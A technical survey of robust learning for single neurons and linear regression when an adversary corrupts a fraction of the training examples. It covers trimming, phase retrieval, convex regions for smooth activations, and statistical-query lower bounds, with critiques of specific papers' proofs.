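The learner rarely knows the true fraction ε of corrupted examples, so it has to trim an assumed fraction ε̂. Overestimating ε is safe because the learner still trims at least one clean example for every corrupted example it keeps, so the trimming inequality holds. Rathnashyam and Gittens reach the same conclusion, but they print some of the inequalities backwards and say the learner needs a lower bound on ε when it needs an upper bound.

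The error bounds hold only if the assumed fraction ε̂ replaces the true fraction ε, although the paper describes them as the same bounds. If the true fraction is 1% and the learner assumes 5%, √(ε log(1/ε)) rises from 0.21 to 0.39. The assumed fraction must also satisfy the theorem's limit on corruption. Overestimating the fraction can do much less harm than the bounds suggest. On clean data with symmetric noise, trimming at w* discards large positive and large negative noise terms equally often, so in a large sample w* remains a resting point whatever the assumed fraction.

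In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (2022), Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar run the algorithm once for each guess β of the corrupted fraction, in a decreasing sequence such as 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Let f(β) be the error that the theorem guarantees if the true fraction is at most β. They pick the smallest guess β whose result lies within f(β) + f(β′) of the result for every larger guess β′.

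For example, suppose that a neuron has one weight, the true fraction is 3%, and f(β) = √(β log(1/β)), which gives 0.45, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.21 for guesses of 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Suppose also that the four runs return 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.4. The last result differs from the one before it by 1.5, more than the permitted 0.49, so the rule rejects it and returns 1.9, the result for the 2% guess. Because that guess is below the true fraction, the run has no guarantee of its own. But its result is within the permitted 0.64 of the 4% result, which is within 0.36 of w*, so its error is at most 1.0.

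In general, the rule's error bound is 3 times the bound for the smallest guess that is large enough. A slower rule, which looks for a point common to all the balls around the larger guesses, reduces this factor to 2, and Jain and colleagues prove that no rule can do better. They leave regression and gradient descent as open extensions. Their selection argument uses only distances between results, so it also applies to weight vectors if the learner can compute f. For the neuron theorems, computing f requires knowing the noise level ν, the slope γ, the eigenvalues of Σ and the hidden constants.

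Not knowing ν is an obstacle. Suppose 90% of a set of numbers are 0 and the other 10% are 21. The clean data may all be 0, with no variance and 10% corruption, or the whole set may be clean, with a mean of 2.1. Jain and colleagues use a similar example to show that when both the corruption level and the variance are unknown, no method for estimating a mean can match the usual error of order ν√ε.

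The assumed corruption level mattered less in experiments on mean estimation than these worst cases suggest. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true corruption at 20% and varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%. Most methods that use this setting performed almost the same at every assumed level. One, which the study calls PGD, got worse when the assumed level was too low but not when it was too high.

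## Robust starting points and convex regions for curved activations, 2025 to 2026

Thresholded gradient descent can learn sigmoid and leaky ReLU neurons because their activations never decrease, so no noiseless clean example pushes w away from w*. If an activation decreases over some inputs, some clean examples do push w away from w*. For example, if σ(z) = z², a clean example with w*·x = 1 has y = 1. If w·x = −0.5, the output is 0.25, which is too small. Gradient descent raises the output by making w·x more negative, which moves it further from 1.

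The squared loss then has more than one local minimum. For σ(z) = z² with a single weight, w* = 1 and a standard Gaussian covariate, the expected loss is 3(w² − 1)²/2. It has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0, and it is convex only where |w| exceeds 0.58. With d weights, a random start is nearly perpendicular to w*, and the component of the negative gradient towards w* is only of order 1/√d. An adversary can bias the gradient by an amount that does not shrink with d, so in high dimensions the bias can be larger than this component.

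Theorems for such activations therefore cover two-stage algorithms. A robust method first finds a starting point near w*, and robust gradient descent continues from there in a region where the expected loss is convex.

### Phase retrieval

When σ(z) = z², physicists call the problem phase retrieval, because detectors in optics and X-ray crystallography record a wave's intensity but not its phase. Squaring likewise removes the sign of w*·x, so w* and −w* produce the same labels and the learner may return either.

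Earlier robust methods handled only corrupted labels, which *Median-Truncated Nonconvex Approach for Phase Retrieval with Outliers* (2016) attributes to detector failures, recording errors and missing data. In *Robust Gradient Descent for Phase Retrieval*, Buna and Rebeschini (2024) allow strong contamination of both covariates and labels, along with heavy-tailed noise, but they require the clean covariates to be Gaussian with identity covariance.

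Their second stage uses the robust gradient descent of Prasad and colleagues, started within ‖w*‖/9 of w* or −w*. With enough data, the final error is of order

ν√ε/‖w*‖.

Longer weight vectors are easier to recover because the curvature of the loss grows as ‖w*‖², while the gradient noise grows only as ν‖w*‖. With ν = 1, ε = 0.01 and hidden constants set to 1, the error is 0.1 at ‖w*‖ = 1 and 0.01 at ‖w*‖ = 10.

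Buna and Rebeschini expect this order to be optimal by analogy with estimating a mean when only the variance is bounded, but the analogy is not a proof. For Gaussian noise, the two-point argument gives a lower bound on the error of only order νε/‖w*‖.

Their curvature lemma also contains a mistake. For a loss equal to a quarter of the mean squared residual, it gives the smallest curvature within ‖w*‖/9 of w* as 4‖w*‖². But the curvature at w* is only 2‖w*‖² in every direction perpendicular to w*, and direct calculation gives a minimum of 1.37‖w*‖² over the ball. The bound of 4‖w*‖² holds only in the direction of w*. Their step size still works with the correct value, so the mistake affects the speed of convergence and the constants but not the order of the error.

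For the first stage they offer two methods. One uses the matrix E[yxxᵀ] = ‖w*‖²I + 2w*w*ᵀ, whose top eigenvector points along w*. The learner estimates each of its d columns with a robust mean estimator. The errors in the columns add up to order √(dε), so this method tolerates only an ε of order 1/d, and it needs about d² log d examples. The other method uses the covariance of the vector yx,

(3‖w*‖⁴ + ν²)I + 12‖w*‖²w*w*ᵀ,

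which has the same top eigenvector. Robust covariance estimators need only order d examples and tolerate a fraction ε that does not fall with d, but nobody knows how to compute them efficiently. In both methods, a robust average of the labels gives the length of the starting vector, since E[y] = ‖w*‖².

Buna and Rebeschini noted that an efficient robust method for the top eigenvector alone would be enough. Das and Batra (2026), in *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption*, showed that an existing filter for robust principal component analysis can find this eigenvector efficiently. The filter requires bounded vectors, so they first set yx to zero wherever its length exceeds a cutoff of order √d‖w*‖², with a multiplier that depends on the noise. The cutoff must balance two effects, since a much lower one would distort the covariance and a much higher one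 would weaken the filter. At their cutoff, the covariance changes by at most 0.16‖w*‖⁴, while the top eigenvalue exceeds the others by 12‖w*‖⁴, so the top eigenvector changes very little.

The result is the first polynomial-time guarantee for a constant ε. The final error is the same, the sample size is of order d, and the running time is of order N²d, both up to logarithmic factors. For N = 10,000 and d = 100, N²d is 10 billion operations, on a dataset of a million numbers.

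If the noise has an unknown mean, the learner can remove it by pairing examples. Half the difference between two labels equals

(w*·b)(w*·c) + noise,

where b = (x + x′)/√2 and c = (x − x′)/√2 are independent Gaussian vectors and the noise has mean zero. Pairing can double the corrupted fraction, because one bad example spoils a pair. Das and Batra extend their start to this case and fix a gap in how Buna and Rebeschini had estimated ‖w*‖.

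In 2025, Dong and co-authors claimed a near-linear running time for noiseless labels. Das and Batra found that the proof relied on a false inequality. The probability that a Gaussian's fourth power exceeds a multiple of log z falls more slowly than any negative power of z, but the inequality requires it to fall at least as fast as z⁻³. Dong and co-authors have since claimed a repair.

### A convex region around w*

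Das and colleagues extended the two-stage approach to a broad class of activations in an ICML 2026 paper. They assume strong contamination, Gaussian covariates with Σ = I, and ‖w*‖ = 1. The noise has mean zero and the same variance and fourth moment at every x. The learner knows the activation σ, which must be twice continuously differentiable, so the theorem excludes the ReLU and the leaky ReLU.

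The curvature of the expected loss at w* is given by the matrix E[σ′(w*·x)²xxᵀ]. Let Z = w*·x, a standard Gaussian variable. The component of x in any direction perpendicular to w* is independent of Z and has variance 1, so the curvature in that direction is E[σ′(Z)²]. Along w*, it is E[Z²σ′(Z)²]. These are the only two eigenvalues, whatever the dimension d, and μ denotes the smaller one.

For σ(z) = tanh(z), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, the slope is 1 − tanh²(z). The curvature is 0.464 perpendicular to w* and 0.108 along it. The curvature is smaller along w* because tanh is steep only near z = 0, where Z² is small.

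Away from w*, the curvature matrix becomes

E[(σ′(w·x)² + (σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))σ″(w·x))xxᵀ].

The second term can be negative, and it can destroy convexity if w is far from w*. To bound the change, Das and colleagues follow the straight line from w* to w. They show that no eigenvalue moves by more than 3√15 · M · ‖w − w*‖, where M depends on the average fourth powers of σ′ and σ″. The smallest curvature therefore stays above μ/2 as long as w is within

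R = μ/(6√15 · M)

of w*. (M itself depends slightly on R, so they solve for R numerically.) Both μ and M are averages over a single Gaussian variable, so R does not depend on d.

The radius R does not shrink with d, but it can still be small. For tanh, M is 0.463 and R is about 0.01, so a starting vector of length 1 must point within about half a degree of w*. The formula gives a smaller radius than necessary, at least for σ(z) = z², where R = 0.031. The ball of Buna and Rebeschini has radius 0.11, and by the calculation above, the curvature throughout it is still at least 68% of the smallest curvature at w*.

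### A start from squared labels

To reach the convex region, the learner again looks at the vector yx. For a general activation,

E[y²xxᵀ] = (ν² + E[σ(Z)²])I + 2c · w*w*ᵀ,

where c = E[σ′(Z)² + σ(Z)σ″(Z)]. If c is positive, w* is the top eigenvector. Das and colleagues call this condition expected squared convexity, because 2c is the average second derivative of σ². (Their remark on this leaves out the factor 2.) A standard identity for Gaussian variables gives 2c = E[σ(Z)²(Z² − 1)], so c is positive when outputs tend to be larger in size where |w*·x| is large. For tanh, c is 0.182. For a cosine it is −0.14, which makes w* a bottom eigenvector, and the theorem doesn't apply.

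The learner estimates the top eigenvector with a near-linear-time algorithm from *Black-Box k-to-1-PCA Reductions* (2024). The algorithm returns a unit vector û along which the second moment of yx is at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the largest, with ρ of order C₄²√ε. The constant C₄ limits how heavy the tails of yx are. For every direction v, the fourth root of the average of (v·yx)⁴ is at most C₄ times the square root of the average of (v·yx)².

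If û is at angle θ to w*, the second moment along û is 2c sin²θ below its maximum. Ignoring the dependence on c and the eigenvalues, sin²θ is therefore at most of order C₄²√ε, and θ is at most of order C₄ε^(1/4). For a tanh neuron with noiseless labels, ε = 0.0001 and ρ = √ε, the guarantee allows an angle of 8 degrees, which is far outside the certified convex region.

The ε^(1/4) error that Das and colleagues describe as a fundamental floor for robust spectral estimators is a floor only for arguments that use the second moment along û. When a fixed gap separates the top eigenvalue from the rest, an error of order √ε in the whole matrix rotates its top eigenvector by only order √ε, and the covariance estimators of Buna and Rebeschini achieve this if computing time is unlimited. *Black-Box k-to-1-PCA Reductions* proves a lower bound for robust principal component analysis, but for fourth moments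 its construction raises the top eigenvalue above the others by only order √ε, so the bound doesn't rule out a smaller angular error when the gap is fixed.

When robust gradient descent starts inside the convex region, it reduces the error to order ν√ε. For tanh, the bound is about 14ν√ε with hidden constants set to 1, and it is zero when the labels have no noise.

The table gives the constants for the six activations that Das and colleagues check, with E[σ′(Z)] added by direct calculation. Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

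| Activation | Curvature along w* | Curvature perpendicular to w* | R | c | E[σ′(Z)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.031 | 0.21 |
| tanh | 0.108 | 0.464 | 0.0095 | 0.182 | 0.61 |
| Probit, Φ(z) | 0.031 | 0.092 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.28 |
| z² | 12 | 4 | 0.031 | 6 | 0 |
| GELU, zΦ(z) | 0.578 | 0.456 | 0.039 | 0.486 | 0.50 |
| Swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.517 | 0.379 | 0.053 | 0.417 | 0.50 |

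GELU and Swish are smooth variants of the ReLU that language models use in their gated layers. As z decreases from zero, both fall below zero and then rise back towards it, so they are not monotone. GELU reaches its minimum of −0.17 near z = −0.75. Das and colleagues give the first efficient guarantees for these activations when an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of covariates and labels.

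### Less noise should not mean less tolerance

The theorem tolerates a fraction ε of at most order

c² · min(R⁴, 1)/(C₄⁴(ν² + E[σ(Z)²] + c)²),

along with some weaker limits. The fourth power of R appears because the start has error of order ε^(1/4) and must land within R of w*.

Das and colleagues set C₄ to a multiple of (E[σ(Z)⁸]^(1/8) + K₄)/ν, where K₄ is the fourth root of the noise's fourth moment. (The multiple is 3 in the lemma and 4 in its proof.) As the noise vanishes, C₄ grows without bound and the tolerated ε shrinks like ν⁴, so the theorem allows no corruption when the labels are noiseless.

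This comes from a loose step in the proof. The average of (v·yx)² is at least ν² + E[σ(Z)²] for every unit vector v, but the proof uses only the ν² term. Keeping both terms replaces ν in the denominator of C₄ with √(ν² + E[σ(Z)²]), which stays above a positive constant. The table shows the effect for a tanh neuron with Gaussian noise, with the multiple 4 and the other hidden constants set to 1.

| ν | Largest ε as printed | Largest ε with both terms |
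|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

With the correction, tolerance improves as the noise falls, as it should. The limit on ε in Das and Batra's theorem for phase retrieval also rises to a fixed constant as the noise vanishes. The printed limits of Buna and Rebeschini have the opposite error. They grow without bound as ν falls, although the mean estimator they use requires ε to stay below a constant at every noise level.

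Even the corrected limits for tanh are far too small for any real dataset. In their abstract, Das and colleagues claim recovery from "a constant fraction" of corrupted examples. The fraction does not depend on d, but at ν = 1 it is one example in 20 trillion. The number of examples needed to find the starting point grows as d log d/ε^(3/2), so at d = 100 and the largest permitted ε, the theorem requires more than 10²⁴ examples.

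### A simpler start for most activations

For five of the six activations, the learner does not need squared labels. The same Gaussian identity gives

E[yx] = E[σ′(Z)] · w*,

so whenever E[σ′(Z)] is not zero, a robust average of yx points along w*. According to Das and colleagues, a 2017 method by Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina for clean data relies on a similar condition. A robust mean estimator has error of order √ε here, so the starting point does too, and the tolerated ε depends on R² instead of R⁴.

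For a sigmoid with ν = 0.1 and Gaussian noise, the squared-label start tolerates an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰, even with the corrected C₄. If the learner instead subtracts ½ from every label, which removes needless variance, and robustly averages (y − ½)x, the limit on ε rises to 0.13% for the first stage and is then about 0.10% for robust gradient descent. These figures again set hidden constants to 1, but they are large enough to describe a real dataset. The calculation combines known results and is not a published theorem.

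The robust average of y(û·x) also determines the sign of û, which the proof of Das and colleagues leaves open. An eigenvector algorithm cannot distinguish û from −û, so the start may lie near −w*. Das and colleagues write that the argument near −w* is the same as near w*, which is true for z² but not for GELU, where −w* is not a solution and the convexity theorem covers no region around it. For GELU, the clean value of the average is about 0.5 if û is near w* and about −0.5 if û is near −w*.

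Squared labels are still useful when E[σ′(Z)] is zero, as it is for every even activation and some others, such as z³ − 3z. For z³ − 3z, E[yx] and E[y(xxᵀ − I)] both vanish, so neither average gives any information about w*. Das and colleagues list activations of this kind as an open problem that would need averages of third or higher order. But c and the smaller curvature are both 18 for z³ − 3z, so this function satisfies both of their conditions. Only the choice between w* and −w* needs a further step, such as comparing robust estimates of the loss at both.

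### Fresh examples at every step

All three papers use a new batch of examples for each gradient step, as Prasad and colleagues do. Das and Batra let the learner request new batches from the contaminated source. Das and colleagues instead split one contaminated dataset at random and show that every part is then likely to contain at most a 2ε fraction of corrupted examples.

Splitting controls the number of corrupted examples but does not make the parts independent. A strong adversary sees all N clean examples before the split, so it can tailor its changes in one part to the clean data in another. A bound on the gradient error that holds for all w in the convex region at once would solve this problem, but the proof bounds the error only at a fixed w. Das and Batra leave open whether robust gradient descent can work with a single batch.

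### Compared with thresholded gradient descent

For sigmoid neurons, the convex region removes the trimming bounds' worst feature, their dependence on the smallest slope over all possible inputs. With d = 100, Σ = I and ‖w*‖ = 1, the corrected bound for thresholded gradient descent multiplies ν√(ε log(1/ε)) by about 6 × 10¹⁶. The bound of Das and colleagues is about 19ν√ε in any dimension. They also place no limit on the length of corrupted covariates and assume only that the noise has a bounded fourth moment.

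In return, they need much more information about the clean data. Thresholded gradient descent allows sub-Gaussian covariates with any condition number κ, at least for the sigmoid and leaky ReLU, and the learner needs only an upper bound on ‖w*‖. The convex region theorem requires Gaussian covariates with Σ = I. A learner who knows Σ can rescale Gaussian covariates so that Σ = I, but the vector to recover then becomes Σ^(1/2)w*, with Σ the original covariance, and the learner has to know its length.

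The learner can in principle handle a known length ‖w*‖ other than 1 by absorbing it into the activation, but the constants can become much worse. For tanh, the curvature along w* falls from 0.108 at ‖w*‖ = 1 to about 0.00017 at ‖w*‖ = 10. Some deterioration of this kind is unavoidable for S-shaped activations, and the error that no learner can avoid also grows with ‖w*‖.

The final error also remains of order √ε. Trimmed maximum likelihood achieves an error of order ε log(1/ε) for linear neurons with Gaussian noise, and Das and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can come close to this error for general activations. They report no experiments, but expect the main practical difficulties to be numerical stability and tuning the filters.

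## Limits on efficient algorithms, 2018 to 2026

When the adversary edits covariates, trimming after a filter is efficient but needs Σ. Regression depth works without Σ, but no efficient algorithm for it is known. It is hard to rule out a fast algorithm that comes close to an error of order νε without Σ, because an unconditional proof would imply that P differs from NP. Researchers instead prove limits for restricted classes of algorithms that include nearly all the known ones.

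### Algorithms that see only averages

In the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced, an algorithm receives approximate averages instead of individual examples. It submits a function q of one example, with values between −1 and 1, and receives some number within a tolerance τ of the true average of q. It can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Averaging q over about 1/τ² examples gives this accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples. The number of queries serves as a proxy for computing time.

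Gradient descent fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples. Filtering requires the variance along a direction and the share of examples above a threshold, which are also averages. Even trimming fits, because the learner can find the cutoff by querying the share of examples with a loss below a given value, then query the average gradient below that cutoff. In their 2018 paper on linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues observed that all the recent algorithms for robust estimation in high dimensions fit the model.

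An SQ lower bound relies on no unproved assumption, but algorithms outside the SQ model can sometimes beat it. Gaussian elimination, for example, recovers a hidden parity of d input bits from roughly d noiseless labels, a task on which SQ algorithms need exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. The SQ model also allows answers to be wrong in the most harmful way that the tolerance permits, whereas sampling errors are random. An SQ bound is therefore good evidence that gradient descent, filtering and similar methods will fail, but weaker evidence about algorithms in general.

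### When the learner knows the covariance

When the covariates have identity covariance (Σ = I), efficient algorithms face no serious obstacle. Like SEVER, the 2018 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues alternates between fitting by least squares and filtering out suspicious samples. It checks the tails of the residuals, of the covariates along one suspicious direction, and of the products of residual and covariate. It returns the current least-squares fit ŵ once the data pass all three checks.

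The products (y − ŵ·x)x average to zero at the fit, whereas on clean data alone they would average to w* − ŵ. After the checks, the corrupted examples can account for a difference of at most order

ε log(1/ε)√(ν² + r²), where r = ‖ŵ − w*‖.

For small ε, r is therefore at most of order νε log(1/ε).

The harder part of the proof is showing that a sample of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is enough. A typical clean covariate has length √d, so if a candidate weight vector points along it, that single example can add d²/N to the second moment of the products. The checks would then need a sample of order d² to work for every candidate. The algorithm avoids this requirement by temporarily setting aside the examples with large residuals.

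According to the April 2026 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues, a 2023 algorithm reaches the optimal order νε, without the logarithmic factor, in near-linear time under Huber contamination.

### Hiding the signal in an unknown covariance

A learner who does not know Σ can estimate it first and then rescale the covariates. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2018 that this keeps the error at order νε log(1/ε) but requires about d²/ε² additional examples, which need no labels. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the sample grows from 400,000 to 400 million examples at ε = 0.05, and from 10 million to 10 billion at ε = 0.01. At eight bytes per number, the covariates for ε = 0.05 take up 3.2 terabytes instead of 3.2 gigabytes.

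Their lower bound suggests that efficient algorithms cannot avoid most of this sample requirement. It applies to Huber contamination, Gaussian covariates and an unknown Σ with all eigenvalues between ½ and 1. An SQ algorithm that uses well under d² examples has an error of at least order √ε on some of these distributions, unless it makes a number of queries exponential in a power of d.

Each hard distribution depends on a direction v that the learner does not know. The weight vector is a small multiple of √ε · v. The clean covariates have variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to v and a smaller variance along v. Among clean examples with a given label y, the component v·x has variance 2/3 and a mean proportional to √ε · y. For each value of y, the adversary adds examples so that the first three moments of v·x match those of a standard Gaussian. The share of added examples needed to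 cancel the mean grows with the square of that mean, so averaged over y it is of order ε and fits within the adversary's budget.

At ε = 0.05, the planted examples have a mean square of about 7.3 along v. A learner that knew Σ would detect the excess variance in that direction, but one that does not observes variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between labels and covariates.

The fourth moment along v still reveals the signal, but the learner has to find v among all the directions in d dimensions. The similarity between two such datasets with hidden directions v and v′, beyond what they share with plain Gaussian data, is proportional to (v·v′)⁴, which is about 3/d² for random directions. A query can detect more than a tiny share of the possible directions only if its tolerance is at most about the square root of this, which is of order 1/d and requires about d² examples.

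The formal theorem is weaker than the paper's informal version, which omits two qualifications. First, the formal theorem divides the sample size d² by a factor e^(O(1/ε)). If the hidden constant is 1, the theorem requires more than d examples only when ε exceeds 1/log d, which is 14% at d = 1,000. Second, the theorem has a free exponent c, and it rules out algorithms that use fewer than about 2^(d^c) · d^(4c−2) queries and d^(2−4c) examples. At d = 1,000 and c = ¼, the query bound is below one, so the theorem rules out no algorithm. The theorem is asymptotic in d and gives no usable bound for a dataset of ordinary size.

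Small corruption levels are easier to handle. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 algorithm that estimates the covariance robustly from about ε²d² + d examples, up to a factor of an arbitrarily small power of d. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.016, ε²d² is about 250 million, compared with a trillion for d². The 2025 work also gives evidence that efficient methods cannot use substantially fewer than ε²d² examples.

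### Between d and d² examples

A learner without enough data to estimate Σ can still run robust gradient descent or related methods, but the guarantees for these methods get worse as the condition number κ grows. Adil and colleagues improved the best of these guarantees and showed that part of the dependence on κ is probably unavoidable.

Adil and colleagues analyse a 2021 algorithm that alternates between fitting the weights and filtering the examples. For Gaussian covariates under strong contamination, they prove a prediction error ‖Σ^(1/2)(w − w*)‖ of order ν√(κε), provided εκ is below a constant. Up to logarithmic factors, the sample size N is of order d/ε⁴ and the running time is of order Nd√κ/ε. The 2021 analysis required a sample of order d²/ε³ for the same error.

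The new analysis reduces the sample size N needed for one step of the proof. The filter works only if the average of (u·x)²(v·x)² stays bounded for all pairs of directions u and v after the learner drops the few examples with very large u·x. The old proof bounded the chance of failure for one u by about e^(−N/d). Since there are about e^d directions to cover, N had to exceed d². For Gaussian covariates, the components along u and perpendicular to it are independent, which lowers the bound to about e^(−ε²N). A sample of order d/ε² is then enough for this step. The remaining factor of 1/ε² comes from a crude count of the dropped examples, and a sharper bound for rare events would probably remove it.

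The table compares the options for d = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and ν = 1, without constants or logarithms.

| Method | Requirement | Sample size | Examples | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with three checks | Σ known | d/ε² | 400,000 | 0.15 |
| The same after estimating Σ | none on κ | d²/ε² | 400 million | 0.15 |
| Alternating fit and filter, 2026 analysis | κ up to order 1/ε | d/ε⁴ | 160 million | 0.45 at κ = 4 |
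| Earlier fast methods | κ up to order 1/√ε | d/ε | 20,000 | 0.89 at κ = 4 |
| Regression depth | unlimited computing time | d/ε² | 400,000 | 0.05 |

The new sample size is linear in d, but it is smaller than the d²/ε² needed to estimate Σ first only if ε exceeds 1/√d, which is 3.2% at d = 1,000. At the same d and ε = 0.01, the new method would need 100 billion samples, ten times as many as estimating Σ first, and its error would be larger. The result is most useful in very high dimensions and for covariates that the earlier methods cannot handle. At ε = 0.05, the earlier guarantees hold for κ up to about 4.5, and the new one holds up to about 20.

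Adil and colleagues also extended the SQ lower bound to larger κ. They reduce the variance of the clean covariates along v to 1/κ, so the labels carry even less information about the weight in that direction. The adversary can then hide a weight vector of length proportional to κ√ε, whose effect on predictions is of order √(κε). An SQ algorithm with an error of smaller order needs exponentially many queries or about d²/(√κ · e^(O(1/ε))) examples. On these data, always returning zero is therefore nearly as good as any SQ algorithm that uses fewer queries and examples than this.

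The 2018 lower bound covered only κ up to 2. The new bound matches the error of the new algorithm, so fast algorithms that use few examples seem unable to avoid the factor √κ, which also appears in the guarantee for robust gradient descent. However, this evidence covers κ only up to order log d, because the bound requires εκ to be below a constant and is informative only if ε is at least of order 1/log d.

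### Too much corruption for the condition number

All the fast methods that use about d examples require ε to be small compared with 1/κ or 1/κ². A simple attack shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose ε = 0.1, κ = 9, and the labels have no noise. The clean covariates have standard deviation ⅓ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction, and the clean labels are y = a(v·x) for some number a. The adversary plants 10% of the examples, with standard deviation 3 along v and labels y = −(a/9)(v·x).

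The whole dataset then has variance 0.9/9 + 0.1 · 9 = 1 along v, as in every other direction. The covariance between v·x and the label is 0.9 · a/9 − 0.1 · 9 · a/9 = 0, so least squares returns zero however large a is. The first, second and third moments all match those of data whose labels are independent of the covariates. With noiseless labels, an attack of this form works exactly when εκ is at least 1 − ε.

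Adil and colleagues build their lower bound on this kind of attack. They study tests that compute a polynomial of low degree in all the data, a class that includes many methods based on eigenvectors. If εκ is above a constant and ε is well above 1/√d, no such test can reliably distinguish the attacked data from unrelated labels unless N is at least about

min(dε²κ², ε²d²),

up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 4 million examples at κ = 20, 100 million at κ = 100 and 10 billion for every κ above 1,000. An algorithm that predicted the clean responses well could solve the test, so this is evidence that learning the weights is hard too.

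The upper end of this range matches the number of examples that efficient methods need to estimate Σ. For κ below √d, no known efficient algorithm succeeds with only dε²κ² examples, so efficient algorithms may need more.

### Clean covariates and randomly exposed labels

The SQ bounds above depend on planted covariates. In their April 2026 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues study the weaker adversary who changes only labels, each open to corruption with probability ε whatever its covariate. The false labels may depend on the covariates. For Gaussian covariates with Σ = I, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is of order

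ν(√(d/N) + ε/√log(Nε²/d + e)),

where e is Euler's number. The second term goes to zero as N grows, even though ε stays fixed.

Examples with large covariates make this possible. With a single weight, ν = 1 and ε = 0.1, false labels make up a tenth of the labels at any given x and can shift the median label by at most 0.14. An error of r in the weight shifts the predicted median by r|x|. A learner that fits medians only to the examples with |x| ≥ 3 therefore has an error of at most 0.14/3 ≈ 0.047, apart from sampling error. Only 0.27% of Gaussian covariates are that large, so the learner needs much more data.

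An adversary who picks which labels to change can defeat this by concentrating its changes on those 0.27%. The paper confirms that the optimal error is again of order ν(√(d/N) + ε) if the corruption rate may vary with the covariate and only its average is ε. It also corrects a 2020 claim that the smaller error was impossible with clean covariates, since the construction behind that claim altered them.

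With many weights, the learner has to select examples separately for each direction. Selecting the longest covariates does not help, because in high dimensions nearly all of them have length close to √d. The optimal estimator uses a version of regression depth that, for each direction, counts only examples with a large component along that direction. Heavier tails make the task easier because large components are more common. For covariates with exponential tails, the √log in the formula becomes log.

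The contamination term shrinks slowly as examples are added, even without limits on computation. With d = 1,000, ε = 0.1, ν = 1 and constants set to 1, it is 0.063 for a million examples and 0.033 for a billion. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 10⁴⁸ examples.

Efficient algorithms probably can't achieve even this gain. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that an SQ algorithm with error νε/K needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(K²)), where Ω hides a constant factor. Without computational limits, about (d/ε²)e^(K²) examples are enough. The lower bound again hides the weight vector in an unknown direction. Because the signal is weak compared with ε, the adversary can match on the order of K² moments instead of three, and each additional matched moment makes the direction harder to find. For any fixed K, the theorem's tolerance is only polynomially small, not exponentially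 small as stated in the introduction, so an efficient algorithm could still improve on νε by a constant factor.

Reaching the order νε itself is easy in this setting. Median regression, which minimises the average of |y − w·x|, is a linear program. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an error of order ν(√(d/N) + ε). For unlimited data, direct calculation gives a bound of

νε/√(1 − 2ε),

or 0.053ν at ε = 0.05. Even if the adversary picks which labels to change, a similar calculation limits the error to 0.073ν at ε = 0.01, compared with an unavoidable 0.031ν. Median regression has no protection against leverage points, however.

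### Which trimming theorems these limits affect

The 2018 bound gives a good reason for Awasthi and colleagues to require a known Σ when the adversary edits covariates. If Σ were unknown, any SQ method that uses as few examples as theirs would have an error of at least order √ε for some Gaussian data. The bound does not affect their guarantee for label corruption, because it relies on an adversary that plants covariates.

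The SQ bound does not apply to the corollary of Rathnashyam and Gittens, which does not use Σ, because the corollary assumes that the corrupted covariates are sub-Gaussian. In the hard distributions, the planted examples supply about a third of the second moment along v, however small ε is. Sub-Gaussianity with a fixed variance proxy limits that share to order ε log(1/ε), which rules out this attack.

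Their more general theorem allows any corrupted covariates with squared length up to B. The planted covariates in these lower bounds have squared length of about d, and when B = d, the theorem holds only for ε up to order 1/(κ√d). The low-degree bound applies only when ε is well above 1/√d, and the SQ bounds apply only when ε is at least of order 1/log d. So in high dimensions, no dataset satisfies the conditions of both the theorem and a lower bound.

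The theorem also requires ε to be below a multiple of 1/κ. The low-degree result makes this requirement look more reasonable, because it suggests that some limit of that order may be necessary when the adversary can edit covariates and the learner has too few examples to estimate Σ. There is no such evidence for label corruption.

The April 2026 bound also applies to trimming with corrupted labels. But it adds little when the adversary picks the labels, because the two-point argument already shows that no method can achieve an error below order νε. None of these SQ bounds explains the log(1/ε) factor in the error of trimmed maximum likelihood.

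The three lower bounds also do not explain every error of order √ε. The theorem of Prasad and colleagues for robust gradient descent uses about d²/ε examples, and the 2018 bound applies only to algorithms that use fewer. The guarantees of Das and colleagues for curved activations assume Σ = I, which the 2018 bound does not cover. All three lower bounds concern linear neurons only and do not automatically carry over to a sigmoid or a ReLU.
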